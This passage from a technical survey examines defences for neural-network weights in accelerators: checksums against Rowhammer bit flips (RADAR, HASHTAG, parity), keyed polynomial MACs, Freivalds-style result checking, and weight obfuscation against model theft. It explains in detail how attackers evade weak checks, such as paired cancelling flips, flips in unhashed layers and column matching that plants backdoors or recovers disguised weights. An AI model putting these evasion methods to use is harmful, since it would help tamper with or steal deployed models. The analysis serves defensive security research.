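In the second experiment, the attacker avoided the top bit, and about 30 flips in bit 6 did as much damage to ResNet-20 as ten in the top bit. To counter this, Li and colleagues added a third signature bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, which catches every single flip in bit 6. The attacker can then move down to bit 5, where a single flip passes about half the time. The third bit also does not help detect pairs of top-bit flips, which still pass with probability 1/2.

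*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) makes a similar objection. It argues that its backdoor attack, which flips at most one bit per page, would bypass RADAR if it also avoided top bits, but it doesn't test this. It also estimates that protecting every bit of every weight would raise RADAR's extra time on ResNet-20 to about 40%. That seems too high, since RADAR already adds up whole weights, and keeping more bits of M would mainly require more storage. But even storing M in full wouldn't detect changes that cancel, because they leave M the same. Multiplying each weight by a secret random number from a large range, as keyed codes do, would fix this, because the attacker could no longer make changes cancel by getting one sign right.

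The same paper did test an adaptive attack on a different defence, weight reconstruction, which spreads the effect of a changed weight over its neighbours. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, the backdoor in a ResNet-32 worked on 33% of inputs carrying the trigger. When the attacker included the defence in the search for bits to flip, the backdoor worked on 94%, and accuracy on normal inputs was about 90%.

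### Zeroing a group as an attack

Zeroing is much better than leaving a corrupted weight in place, but it also lets an attacker delete a whole group of weights with a single top-bit flip, because that flip always changes the signature. The attacker doesn't need the sign key, and needs the interleaving distance only to choose the most valuable groups.

RADAR's recovery figures indicate how much harm this can do. After ten flips, ResNet-18 with groups of 512 was still 9 percentage points below its original accuracy, although the chip had deleted at most 5,120 of its nearly 12 million weights. ResNet-20 with groups of 32 ended up at 61% accuracy, a loss of 29 points. A few undetected flips account for part of these losses. But the search had selected the flips for the damage they would do to an unprotected network. An attacker who instead ranked the groups by how much the network depends on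 them could probably do more harm with the same ten flips.

The loss also persists, because the flipped bit stays in off-chip memory and the chip finds and deletes the same group in every run until someone reloads the weights. Li and colleagues mention stopping the system, fetching a clean copy or switching to a backup instead, all of which take time. An owner who mainly worries about a driving system suddenly misclassifying everything may accept a controlled loss of 9 points. The security claim should then be that the scheme limits the damage per flip, and someone still has to measure that limit against an attacker who flips bits to get groups deleted.

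### Row sums and parity bits

The checksums by Ozen and Orailoglu and by Burel, Evans and Anghel are simpler than RADAR and contain no secret. They work well against random faults, such as those caused by a stray particle hitting a memory cell.

A row-sum checksum detects any change to a single weight, because the row's sum changes too. It misses two changes only if they are in the same row and cancel. For two random top-bit flips in a 512 by 512 matrix, with positive and negative weights equally common, the probability of this is about 1 in 1,000. A deliberate attacker can make the changes cancel every time by flipping the top bits of a negative and a positive weight in the same row, which raises the first by 128 and lowers the second by 128. If the sums are in off-chip memory, the attacker can also alter the sum itself.

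The parity scheme replaces each weight's lowest bit with a parity bit, so it detects any single flip in a weight but misses any two. Two random flips among the 93 million bits of ResNet-18 fall in the same weight about once in 13 million cases. An attacker, however, can flip the top bit and the parity bit of the same weight, which always passes the check. The progressive attack that needed 13 flips would therefore need at most 26 to evade the check.

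Encrypting the weights in counter mode without a MAC doesn't protect either scheme, because flipping an encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. A pair of flips in one weight still leaves the parity unchanged. For a sum, encryption hides only whether each flip raises or lowers the value. *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network* (2025) describes the equivalent attack on encrypted mobile data. The attacker flips one bit of the message and the corresponding bit of its additive checksum. Because the bits' original values are hidden, the altered packet passes about 50% of the time, the same chance the attacker has against RADAR's secret sign.

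Engineers are still developing sum-based codes. Jin and Xu (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, build linear constraints into the weights so that a chip can detect and correct errors without storing extra parameters. They consider memory faults and computing errors. Any fixed set of linear constraints has a known weakness against a deliberate attacker, because adding a change that itself satisfies the constraints to valid weights gives another valid set. Whether bit flips can produce such a change depends on the constraints, and a claim of security against tampering would have to establish whether they can.

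### HASHTAG and its stated bound

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, offer what most checksum papers lack, a bound on the chance of missing an attack. Their scheme computes an 8-bit hash of a whole layer. It starts from a table T, a random reordering of the numbers 0 to 255, and works through the weights x₁, x₂, … one byte at a time:

hᵢ = T(hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ).

Since T maps different numbers to different results, changing one weight changes every later value, including the final hash, so HASHTAG detects any change confined to a single weight. If the attacker changes several weights, exactly one of the 256 possible values for the last changed weight restores the original hash. Javaheripi and Koushanfar conclude that the chance of missing the attack is (1/256)ˡ, where l is the number of checked layers in which several weights have changed. When they altered between 2 and 16 randomly chosen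 bytes in a stream of 1,000, the miss rate settled at 0.004, matching the predicted 1/256.

The counting is correct, but it gives a probability only if the attacker can't tell which of the 256 values is the right one. The derivation assumes that the attacker doesn't try to preserve the hash, because the order in which the scheme reads the weights is secret. Under the threat model, the attacker may know the table T. An attacker who also knew the order could try a few hundred combinations of flips on an ordinary computer and keep one that leaves the hash unchanged.

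The chance that tampering passes therefore depends on how many orders are possible. The example given is to go through the four dimensions of a convolutional layer in a different sequence, which allows 24 orders. If the owner picks one of these, a guess has at least a 1 in 24 chance of success, more than ten times the stated rate. A random order of all the weights would be far harder to guess, but the chip would have to store or generate it. Keeping T secret would also help. For two neighbouring weights and a random table, the chance of a match is about 1 in 255, close to the figure claimed. Eight bits is still a low level of security against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

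HASHTAG's choice of layers leaves a larger gap. To save time, it hashes only the layers that a sensitivity analysis marks as the most likely targets, such as two of the 21 layers in ResNet-18. In 50 runs of the progressive attack on each of six networks, hashing between one and five layers, depending on the network, was enough to detect every attack. But the threat model assumes that the attacker knows which layers are hashed, and such an attacker can flip bits in the other layers with no chance of detection. The tested attack did not try to do this. *Don't Knock* had raised the same objection to an earlier scheme that checks only sensitive layers, because the paper's own attack can use any layer.

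Closing this gap would take little memory. Each hashed layer needs one byte for the hash and 256 for the table, so covering all of ResNet-18 would take about 5.4 KB, roughly as much as RADAR uses. Hashing every weight would take longer than the reported times, which cover only the selected layers.

### Which flips an attacker can place

The calculations so far assume that the attacker can flip any chosen bit. Real attackers have less freedom, so a weak checksum may protect somewhat better in practice. *ROBBIN*, by Roy, Wang and colleagues, puts the share of memory cells vulnerable to Rowhammer at only about 0.05%. It reports that early backdoor attacks ignored this limit and required 12 or 84 freely chosen flips in a ResNet-20.

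That share gives an idea of how much the parity scheme slows an attacker down. If vulnerable cells are spread independently, about one memory page in a thousand contains a byte in which both the top and the bottom bit can flip. A gigabyte has 262,144 pages, so roughly 270 would qualify. Fewer are useful, because a vulnerable cell may flip in only one direction. The attack remains possible, but the attacker has to find these pages and get the victim's weights placed there.

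Attackers have become better at working within such limits. *DeepHammer* (2020) scans the memory first and then searches only among bits that the hardware can flip. OneFlip, a 2025 attack that Roy and colleagues list, needs only one flip in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights. Their own attack, ROBBIN, scores each possible placement of a page of weights by the backdoor effect of all the flips that would occur there, including unwanted ones. It tries the 20 most promising placements and keeps the best one that preserves normal accuracy. An attacker facing a public checksum could also reject any placement whose flips the checksum would detect. Row sums and parity bits involve no secret, so the attacker can compute exactly which placements they would detect.

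Other defences try to reduce the damage each flip does. *RA-BNN* (Rakin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) restricts weights and most intermediate values to a single bit. In a ResNet-20, this raised the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to random guessing from 28 to 1,080, but accuracy without any attack fell from 92.7% to 82.3%. Widening the layers recovered much of the loss. On the larger ImageNet task, 5,000 flips lowered the improved network's accuracy from 60.9% to 37.1%. These counts come from one search method, and a better one might need fewer flips.

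The tests of RADAR and HASHTAG all used image classifiers. A language model with 8 billion weights in groups of 512 would need about 3.9 MB of protected on-chip memory for RADAR's signatures alone. Larger groups would save space, but the chip would delete more weights whenever it found a change. Lee and colleagues add that short checksums have a higher relative overhead when designers store weights with fewer bits.

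On GPUs, an attacker may not need to change the weights. RADAR's threat model excludes attackers who can corrupt the core of the operating system, since they would control the machine anyway. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier attack, GPUBreach, that uses Rowhammer to alter the GPU's page tables, which record which program may access which part of memory, and then gains control of the whole system. Even a strong checksum over the weights does not cover the page tables.

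## Checksums that come with a proof

RADAR misses pairs of top-bit flips half the time because its secret signs have only two possible values. Replacing the signs with secret numbers from a very large set gives a checksum with a proven bound on the chance of missing any given change to the weights. A similar idea lets a chip check its multiplications as well as its stored data.

### A hash that rarely collides

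A keyed checksum is a family of functions, and the secret key s selects one of them, H_s. Cryptographers call the family ε-almost universal if, for any two different messages m and m′,

Pr[H_s(m) = H_s(m′)] ≤ ε,

where the probability is over the random choice of s. The definition covers every m′, whether it came from Rowhammer, a laser or a search method that nobody has published yet.

A polynomial hash satisfies this definition. Take a group of 512 eight-bit weights and read it as 64 words of 64 bits, m₁ to m₆₄. Treat each word as an element of the field with 2⁶⁴ elements, a number system in which adding, multiplying or dividing two words (except by zero) always gives another 64-bit word. The hash is

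H_s(m) = m₁·s⁶⁴ + m₂·s⁶³ + … + m₆₄·s.

The chip needs one multiplication per word. It starts from zero, adds the next word, multiplies by s and repeats.

To prove the bound, suppose an attacker changes the group from m to m′, and let dᵢ = m′ᵢ − mᵢ. The two hashes agree only if

d₁·s⁶⁴ + d₂·s⁶³ + … + d₆₄·s = 0.

At least one dᵢ is not zero, so the left side is a non-zero polynomial in s of degree at most 64. In a field, such a polynomial has at most 64 roots. The attacker picked the change without knowing s, and s is equally likely to be any of the 2⁶⁴ elements. The chance that s is a root is therefore at most 64/2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁵⁸.

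In a smaller example, the data is two words, 4 and 9, and arithmetic is modulo 13. An attacker changes the words to 5 and 8. The two changes cancel in the sum, so a plain checksum always accepts them. The polynomial hash accepts them only if s² − s = 0, which holds for two of the 13 possible keys, s = 0 and s = 1.

Each failed attempt rules out at most 64 keys, so the probability that at least one of q attempts succeeds is at most q·2⁻⁵⁸. For a thousand attempts this is about 2⁻⁴⁸, well below the 2⁻³² in the earlier example of a checksum claim.

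### Hiding the tag

The proof fails if the attacker knows the key s, because they could then add any value d to one word and subtract d·s from the next without changing the hash. The key therefore has to stay on the chip, and the attacker must not be able to work it out from anything they see.

A tag in off-chip memory can reveal the secret s. An attacker who knows the weights and reads the tag t can solve H_s(m) = t for s, which leaves at most 64 candidates, and a second group's tag will usually identify the right one. To prevent this, the chip adds a one-time pad r to the hash and stores t = H_s(m) + r. Since r is uniformly random, so is t, whatever s is. The attacker can still change the tag along with the weights, but has to guess how much the hash will change. For any guess δ, H_s(m′) − H_s(m) − δ is again a non-zero polynomial in s of degree at most 64, so the bound is still 2⁻⁵⁸. The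 hash ends in m₆₄·s because, if it ended in m₆₄ alone, an attacker could add the same value to the last word and to the tag, and the chip would always accept the change.

As with encryption, the chip must use each pad only once, because two tags with the same pad would give the attacker an equation for s. The chip can compute the pads with AES from the group's address and version number, as in counter mode. This adds a small term to the bound for the chance of breaking AES. The checksum with its pad is a MAC. If the tags stay in protected memory on the chip, as RADAR's signatures do, the hash needs no pad and the bound doesn't depend on any assumption about a cipher.

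### One tag per group or one per layer

ResNet-18 has about 22,900 groups of 512 weights. RADAR's two bits per group take 5.6 KB, and 64 bits per group would take about 180 KB. That is a lot for a small chip, because the phone-class accelerator that Xuan and colleagues simulated has a total of 480 KB of on-chip memory.

The tags can cover larger groups. ResNet-18 stores its weights in 21 tensors, which are the weight arrays of its layers. One 64-bit tag per tensor takes 168 bytes in total, about 1/34 of RADAR's storage. The bound weakens with length, because a longer message gives a polynomial with more possible roots. The largest tensor has 2,359,296 weights, or 294,912 words, so the chance of a collision rises to about 2⁻⁴⁶. Doubling the tag to 128 bits more than offsets this increase.

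| Scheme for ResNet-18 | Tags | Storage | Chance that the best single change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, 2 bits per group | 22,900 | 5.6 KB | at least 1/2 |
| Polynomial hash, 64 bits per group | 22,900 | 180 KB | at most 2⁻⁵⁸ |
| Polynomial hash, 64 bits per tensor | 21 | 168 bytes | at most about 2⁻⁴⁶ |
| Polynomial hash, 128 bits per tensor | 21 | 336 bytes | at most about 2⁻¹¹¹ |

The storage saving grows with model size. A language model with 8 billion weights typically has a few hundred weight matrices, so one 128-bit tag per matrix would take a few kilobytes in total, while RADAR's signatures would take 3.9 MB.

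With one tag per tensor, the chip can no longer locate a fault within the tensor. It can't zero a group of 512 weights and carry on, but has to fetch a clean copy of up to 2.25 MB or stop. Detection is also late, because the hash is complete only when the last word has arrived, and by then the accelerator has already multiplied the earlier tiles. A single tag for the whole model delays the result further, and Xuan and colleagues note that such a check finishes only when inference does. Late detection is acceptable if the chip holds back its answer until every check has passed, but it is less suitable for a control system that has to act on each answer immediately.

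The chip must also hash the weights every time it fetches them. If it checks a tensor once and then reads some tiles again from off-chip memory, an attacker can alter those tiles between the check and the second read.

Some designs build a layer's tag by XORing the MACs of its blocks. Xuan and colleagues point out that XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker can swap two tiles and still pass the check. To fix this, they include the address, version, layer number and block index in each block's MAC. Within a tensor, the polynomial hash already detects swaps because it uses a different power of s for each position.

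### Parity under encryption

*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a chip that has a strong check without storing any tags. The chip, built for a smart card that recognises thumbprints, gives each weight a parity bit, as Burel, Evans and Anghel do. It then encrypts the weights with Craft, a lightweight block cipher that also takes the memory address as input.

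The chip handles weights in blocks of 64, or 64 bytes (the paper gives the size as 0.5 kB, but it is 0.5 kilobits). It puts the lowest bits of all 64 weights in one row, the next bits in another, and so on, then encrypts each of the eight rows. Altering a single encrypted bit scrambles the whole row, which affects many weights. Maji and colleagues argue that each weight then has the right parity with probability 1/2, so a tampered block passes with probability (1/2)⁶⁴.

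This estimate becomes exact if we assume that, for each address, Craft behaves like a random one-to-one mapping of 64-bit rows. An attacker who alters one row is always caught, because different encrypted rows decrypt to different rows, so at least one bit changes and the weight containing it fails its parity check. If the attacker alters several rows, the changes must cancel in all 64 weights. Whatever the other rows decrypt to, at most one of the 2⁶⁴ − 1 possible changes to the last row achieves this. The attacker's chance is therefore at most 1/(2⁶⁴ − 1), which agrees with the paper's figure.

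The arrangement in rows is essential. If the chip encrypted eight whole weights in each 64-bit block, a tampered block would have to satisfy only eight parity checks and would pass about once in 256 attempts. Counter mode would not work either, because pairs of flips can go undetected.

The bound does not cover replays. Maji and colleagues describe the address as the cipher's extra input but mention no version number. If an owner updates the model under the same key, an attacker can put back an old block of 64 weights, and its parity is certain to be correct. The chip protects its inputs in the same way, so an attacker could record the encrypted data of a genuine thumbprint and replay it later, unless something else makes each input unique. Adding a version number or a fresh random value to the cipher's input would prevent these replays.

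Maji and colleagues also injected 100,000 faults into the stored model, and the chip detected all of them. This puts the miss rate for such faults below about 1 in 33,000, or 15 bits, with 95% confidence. The remaining 49 bits come from the argument about the cipher.

The evidence for protection against faults during computation is purely experimental. The cipher runs alongside the arithmetic and carries its own error-detecting circuit, on the theory that an electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disturb the multipliers will disturb the cipher too. The chip caught all 100,000 of these faults as well, but the probe was 4 millimetres wide, and a laser aimed at a single multiplier might leave the cipher untouched. The 2⁻⁶⁴ bound does not cover that case.

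### Checking a matrix product

A proven check on the arithmetic has existed since 1977, when Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to verify a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose an untrusted unit claims that C = AB, where all three are n by n matrices over a field of p elements, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime p. The checker picks a secret random vector r and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr.

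This check takes 3n² multiplications, while the usual way of computing the product takes n³. For n = 512, the check takes about 170 times fewer multiplications.

If C is wrong, the error matrix E = C − AB has a row with a non-zero entry eⱼ. The check passes only if Er = 0, so that row must satisfy e₁r₁ + … + eₙrₙ = 0. For any fixed values of the other entries of r, exactly one of the p possible values of rⱼ satisfies this equation. The chance of accepting a wrong product is therefore at most 1/p, and k independent repetitions reduce this bound to 1/pᵏ.

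If the checker uses a vector of ones instead of the random vector r, it compares only the row sums and misses errors that cancel, as the row-sum checksum does. If an attacker raises one entry by 5 and lowers another in the same row by 5, a checker using r misses the change only if the two entries of r that multiply the altered values are equal.

Any vector that the attacker knows in advance has the same weakness. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) constructed a matrix that passed a check with a known random vector even though its error was half as large as the result itself. To prevent this, they compute the vector from a cryptographic hash of the claimed result, so changing the result also changes the vector. An attacker who can compute this hash can try many wrong results in private until one passes, so the bound on a wrong result's chance of passing has to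 be far smaller than the 1 in 256 they state for eight vectors.

The checker can avoid this problem by drawing a secret vector only after receiving the result. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protocol that first freezes the claimed product, then draws the vector, and lets later steps read only the frozen copy. Without the freeze, the hardware might verify one matrix and then use another. The check is optional because, for small matrices, it may take more work than computing the product in protected hardware.

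### Rounding leaves room for an attacker

Freivalds' proof requires exact arithmetic. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of additions, and different chips add in different orders. Even a correct product rarely passes an exact comparison, so the checker has to allow a tolerance.

Alpay and Başaran set their tolerance at three times the largest deviation they had measured in correct products. For 16-bit numbers, this came to 0.0006 relative to the size of the result. A flipped bit in one product caused a deviation of 0.002, and the check caught it. Errors smaller than the tolerance pass the check no matter how many random vectors the checker uses.

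How much harm an attacker can do within a tolerance depends on how the tolerance was chosen. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) present *TAO*, a system that settles disputes about results by recomputing them. They searched for small changes to intermediate values that stay within the permitted error but alter the network's answer. When they permitted the largest theoretically possible rounding error, up to 2.4% of their attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. None succeeded when they used limits measured on four types of GPU, which were 100 to 1,000 times tighter for models of this kind. This result covers only the attacks they tried, so it doesn't prove that the tighter limits are secure.

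Accelerators with quantized weights mostly avoid the rounding problem because they add whole numbers exactly. A sum of 512 products of signed 8-bit numbers lies between −2²³ and 2²³, so all possible results remain distinct modulo a prime such as 2³¹ − 1. Two repetitions of Freivalds' check then give 62 bits of security. The checker should also reject any entry outside the expected range, because adding p to an entry doesn't change its value modulo p.

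### Slalom and its secret vector

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applies Freivalds' check to whole neural networks. Its trusted part is a TEE, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the rest of the system cannot read or alter. The TEE sends each layer's multiplications to an untrusted GPU, checks the results, and computes the remaining steps, such as ReLU, itself. To keep the arithmetic exact, Slalom rounds weights and inputs to multiples of 1/256 and calculates modulo 2²⁴ − 3. This lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

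For a single input x, a layer with weights W computes y = xW, a vector times a matrix. Freivalds' check saves nothing here, because computing Ws for a random vector s takes as much work as computing xW. But the weights stay the same from one input to the next, so the TEE can compute s̃ = Ws once, in advance, and keep both s and s̃ secret. It then checks each result by testing whether

y·s = x·s̃.

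For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this takes 1,024 multiplications instead of 262,144.

Since s̃ comes from the clean weights, the check also fails if an attacker alters the GPU's copy of W in memory and this changes y. An accelerator could use the same test, with a small protected circuit in place of the TEE. It would have to store a vector for each layer, which takes more space than a 64-bit tag but also lets it check the arithmetic.

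Slalom draws the entries of s from about 2²⁰ values and checks each layer twice, so a wrong result passes with a probability of at most about 2⁻⁴⁰ per layer. Over 50 layers, the total is at most about 1 in 22 billion. Networks verified this way processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as networks run entirely inside the TEE. *Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues) later criticised Slalom's optional privacy protection as slow to prepare, but that protection is separate from this check.

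Reusing s has a cost, because every forged result that the TEE rejects tells the attacker a little about it. A million attempts against the same s raise the bound for one layer from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, so the TEE should draw a new vector after a failure. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, remove the long-lived secret altogether. They draw a fresh vector for each check and save work by making all but t of its entries zero. On its own, such a vector would usually miss an error in a single output. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over at least a fraction δ of the encoded outputs. The chance of missing it in one round is then at most

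(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(p − 1).

The checker needs an encoded copy of the weight matrix, which anyone can compute and verify because the weights are public. Merbaum and colleagues name the storage for these copies as a main bottleneck, so the method is a poor fit for a small chip. It also doesn't suit owners who want to keep their weights secret.

### A tag that survives the arithmetic

*SecNDP* (Xiong, Ke and colleagues, 2022) combines a polynomial hash with a check on computation. It is designed for memory modules that contain simple arithmetic units, which let a processor obtain a weighted sum of stored rows without fetching the rows. The design treats both the memory and its arithmetic units as untrusted.

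The processor encrypts each number by subtracting a pad generated by AES, so a matrix P is stored as C = P − E, where E is the matrix of pads. To compute aP for a public vector a, the memory computes aC, the processor computes aE, and the two are added. For verification, each row carries a tag, which is a polynomial hash of the row modulo the prime q = 2¹²⁷ − 1, hidden by its own pad.

The hash is linear, meaning that the hash of a weighted sum of rows equals the same weighted sum of their hashes:

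H_s(aP) = a₁·H_s(P₁) + … + aₙ·H_s(Pₙ).

The memory can therefore combine the encrypted tags the same way it combines the rows, and return one tag with the result. The processor removes the combined pad from the tag, hashes the result and checks that the hash matches the tag. To pass off a wrong result, an attacker who controls the memory has to find a matching tag without knowing s, which leads to the same kind of polynomial equation as before.

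Xiong and colleagues prove that, for rows of m numbers, the chance that any of Q forgery attempts succeeds is at most m·Q/q, plus terms for the chance of breaking AES. With 1,024 numbers per row, an attacker could make 2⁵³ attempts before m·Q/q reached 2⁻⁶⁴. The theorem also covers replays, provided that trusted software never reuses a version number for the same address.

Linearity also limits the scheme to weighted sums, so the processor has to compute ReLU and other non-linear steps itself. The processor also does as much arithmetic on the pads as the memory does on the data, so the design reduces memory traffic but not computation. A follow-up, *Enabling Low-Cost Secure Computing on Untrusted In-Memory Architectures* (2025), found that SecNDP works best when the public data is smaller than the private data. The processor has to fetch the whole public vector or matrix for its own half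 of the calculation, and when that is large, much of the advantage disappears.

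## Permuted, masked and partly encrypted weights

A checksum can reveal that a weight has changed, but it leaves every weight readable. To stop a thief from copying the model, designers of low-cost defences permute, mask or partly encrypt the stored weights. How strong this protection can be at low overhead depends on when the chip reverses it.

An accelerator that restores each weight before computing with it can use a strong disguise, because removing the disguise takes one small operation per weight, such as an XOR for counter-mode encryption. Other systems have to multiply with the disguised weights and correct the result afterwards. Many designs for phones and computers do this because, as in Slalom, the TEE hands the large matrix multiplications to a GPU that the attacker can observe.

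### Recovering the right output

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs computes xW, where x is the input and W is the weight matrix, with one column per output. The attacker sees only a disguised version of W.

The simplest disguise is a permutation. If Π is a permutation matrix, WΠ contains the columns of W in a different order, so x(WΠ) contains the right outputs in the wrong places. The trusted part of the system knows Π and puts them back:

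(xWΠ)Π⁻¹ = xW.

Reordering the rows works the same way, except that the chip reorders the inputs instead of the outputs. Chaotic Weights and a scheme by Goldstein and colleagues, both from 2021, rely on secret reorderings of this kind.

A careless permutation protects nothing. If the designer reorders the columns of one layer and the rows of the next in the same way, the two changes cancel, because ReLU treats each value separately:

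ReLU(xW₁Π)·Π⁻¹W₂ = ReLU(xW₁)·W₂.

If neighbouring layers still match after a permutation, the stolen weights give correct answers without the key. A useful permutation therefore has to leave the layers mismatched, so that only the chip can connect them.

Scaling multiplies each column by a secret number, and the chip divides the corresponding output by that number. An additive mask R turns W into W + R, and the chip subtracts xR from the result. The amount of computation this takes depends on the structure of R. A sparse mask changes only a few weights. A low-rank mask is the product of a 512 × r matrix A and an r × 512 matrix B, where r is small, so the chip can compute (xA)B in two steps that take little computation.

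| Disguised matrix | Correction | Extra multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, WΠ | reorder the outputs | 0 |
| Scaling, WD | divide each output by its factor | 512 |
| Sparse additive mask, W + S | subtract xS | one per changed weight |
| Low-rank additive mask, W + AB | subtract (xA)B | 1,024 × r |
| Dense additive mask, W + R | subtract xR | 262,144 |

The dense mask in the last row would hide the weights best, but correcting for it takes as many multiplications as computing xW itself. The simpler masks need fewer multiplications because they contain much less randomness. A mask of rank 1 has to hide 262,144 weights with 1,023 numbers that the designer can choose freely.

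### Chips that compute inside the memory

Some chips multiply inside the memory array. Each cell multiplies its stored weight by an input signal, and the wires add up the products. The weights never leave their cells, so the chip cannot decrypt them before using them, and the stored values must be usable as they are.

Zou and colleagues, whose secure weight mapping is one of the six works behind the MIT and Boston survey's remark, invert every bit in some secretly chosen columns. In two's complement, inverting the bits of w gives −w − 1, so a weight of 85 becomes −86. An inverted column therefore produces

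y′ = −y − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₁₂),

and the chip recovers y by adding the sum of the inputs to y′ and changing the sign. It computes this sum once for all columns. Flipping a row is cheaper still in a network whose weights and inputs are all +1 or −1, because negating both the row and its input leaves the products unchanged.

The key has one bit per column, or 512 bits for this layer, which is longer than any AES key. But inverting a column makes it point in almost exactly the opposite direction. An attacker who has the public model that the owner fine-tuned can therefore recover the whole key with 512 comparisons, one per column. Without a public model, the attacker still knows that each weight is one of two values with nearly the same magnitude.

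### Many keys, few comparisons

Permutations have far more possible keys. There are 512! ways to order 512 columns, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶, equivalent to a 3,875-bit key. An attacker who had to try the orders one by one could not finish on any computer.

But an attacker with the public model can work out each column's original position separately. Comparing every stored column with every public column and choosing the nearest takes 512 × 512 = 262,144 (2¹⁸) comparisons, even though the key space is 2³⁸⁷⁵. Each comparison takes 512 multiplications, so the attack needs about 134 million, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second.

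The number of keys sets only an upper limit on the security level, since an attacker can always try them all but may have a faster method. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand as newspaper puzzles. They confirm a few letters at a time, just as the attacker confirms one column at a time.

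How well the matching works depends on how far fine-tuning moves the columns. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, measured this on three Transformer models using cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two columns). A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its public original, an angle of about 2 degrees. The next-closest public column was at 0.80, or about 78 degrees. For the original to be that far away too, fine-tuning would have to add a change at right angles to the column and almost five times its length. No owner would do that, because fine-tuning is meant to keep what the public model has learned.

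### Encrypting only the important weights

SEAL, a 2021 design for partial encryption, ranks the weights by size, encrypts the larger ones and leaves the rest readable. The chip uses the readable weights without decrypting them, which saves much of the encryption traffic. The cipher is sound, but what a thief can do with the readable weights remains an open question.

Designers typically defend these schemes by showing how badly the network performs without the protected weights. NNSplitter, a 2023 scheme that changes about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the original values in a TEE, does very well on this test. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of mask to a 100-class image classifier. The exposed network was right 1.94% of the time, little better than guessing. They then recovered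 a copy with 90.28% accuracy, compared with 90.44% for an unprotected network. The altered weights stood out from their public counterparts, so the attack could replace them with the public values and retrain briefly.

Removing a weight can make a network fail completely even if an attacker could easily replace that weight. Ranking weights by size measures how much they contribute to the output, not how easily an attacker could guess them. For a fine-tuned model, the valuable secret is the difference from the public model, and that difference is spread over all the weights, large and small.

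*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on five designs that divide a network between a TEE and a GPU. One kept the largest 1% of the weights in the TEE. Another, ShadowNet, exposes every convolutional layer but disguises it by transforming and reordering its filters. The thief had a public model and could label less than 1% as much data as the owner had trained on. Stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as those made by a thief who saw only the network's answers, compared with 4.24 times when the network had no protection.

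Moving more layers into the TEE helped, but the best setting varied by network and dataset, so an owner would have to find it by experiment each time. With TEESlice, the study's own proposal, the owner decides what the TEE will hold before training instead of after. The owner leaves the public model unchanged, trains small additional parts on the private data, and keeps them all in the TEE. The GPU then holds only weights that anyone can download, so they don't need to be disguised.

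### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues compared nine published schemes for disguising weights on a GPU. Nearly all reorder columns, scale them, or both. Reordering changes a column's position and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction. ShadowNet also adds a dense mask, but to reduce the TEE's work, it lets the GPU compute part of the correction for the mask. This gives the attacker information about the mask.

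The ArrowMatch attack uses the surviving directions to undo the permutation. It estimates the scaling from the lengths of the public columns, then corrects the remaining errors by training on a little data. The tests covered five schemes, with BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and an image Transformer. The attack identified over 98% of the columns correctly. The copied models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made from the model's answers alone, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were unprotected.

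GroupCover, one of the nine schemes, does change the columns' directions because it replaces each column with a mixture of several. The correction then requires its own matrix multiplication, which makes the scheme much slower. GroupCover also forms its groups from similar columns, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the public model to guess the groups.

Wang and colleagues proposed a cheaper way to change directions, called ArrowCloak. It picks a secret vector v, which is a random combination of the layer's own columns. Each column wᵢ then becomes

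w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

with secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ, and a permutation reorders the results. To recover output i, the TEE computes

xwᵢ = (xw̄ᵢ − qᵢ·xv) / pᵢ.

All the columns share the same product xv, so the TEE computes it only once. The scheme ran 2.83 times faster than keeping the whole model in the TEE. Against it, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than an attacker without access to the weights. The angle-based distance between a column and its disguised version was over 900 times larger than under the earlier schemes.

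These tests used an attack that searches for directions, which ArrowCloak was designed to change. The claim that it resists other attacks rests on a mathematical argument, which is unusual in this family of defences.

### A proof in the wrong direction

The argument refers to learning with errors (LWE), a problem on which much of modern cryptography rests. An LWE instance is a set of equations

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

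where the numbers aᵢ and b are public, the sᵢ are secret and e is a small random error. Without the errors, the secrets would follow from ordinary algebra. With them, and with suitable parameters, cryptographers consider the problem hard. Wang and colleagues rewrote the relation between the public and the disguised weights in this form, with the fine-tuning change in the role of the error, and concluded that recovering the weights is equally hard.

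Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found several gaps in the argument, the most basic being its direction. Writing a problem in the form of a hard one proves only that a method for solving the hard problem would also solve the original one. Sorting a list, for example, is easy even though it can be written as an integer optimization problem, a type that is hard in general. A proof of security has to turn any LWE instance into a set of ArrowCloak weights, so that any method for breaking ArrowCloak would also solve LWE.

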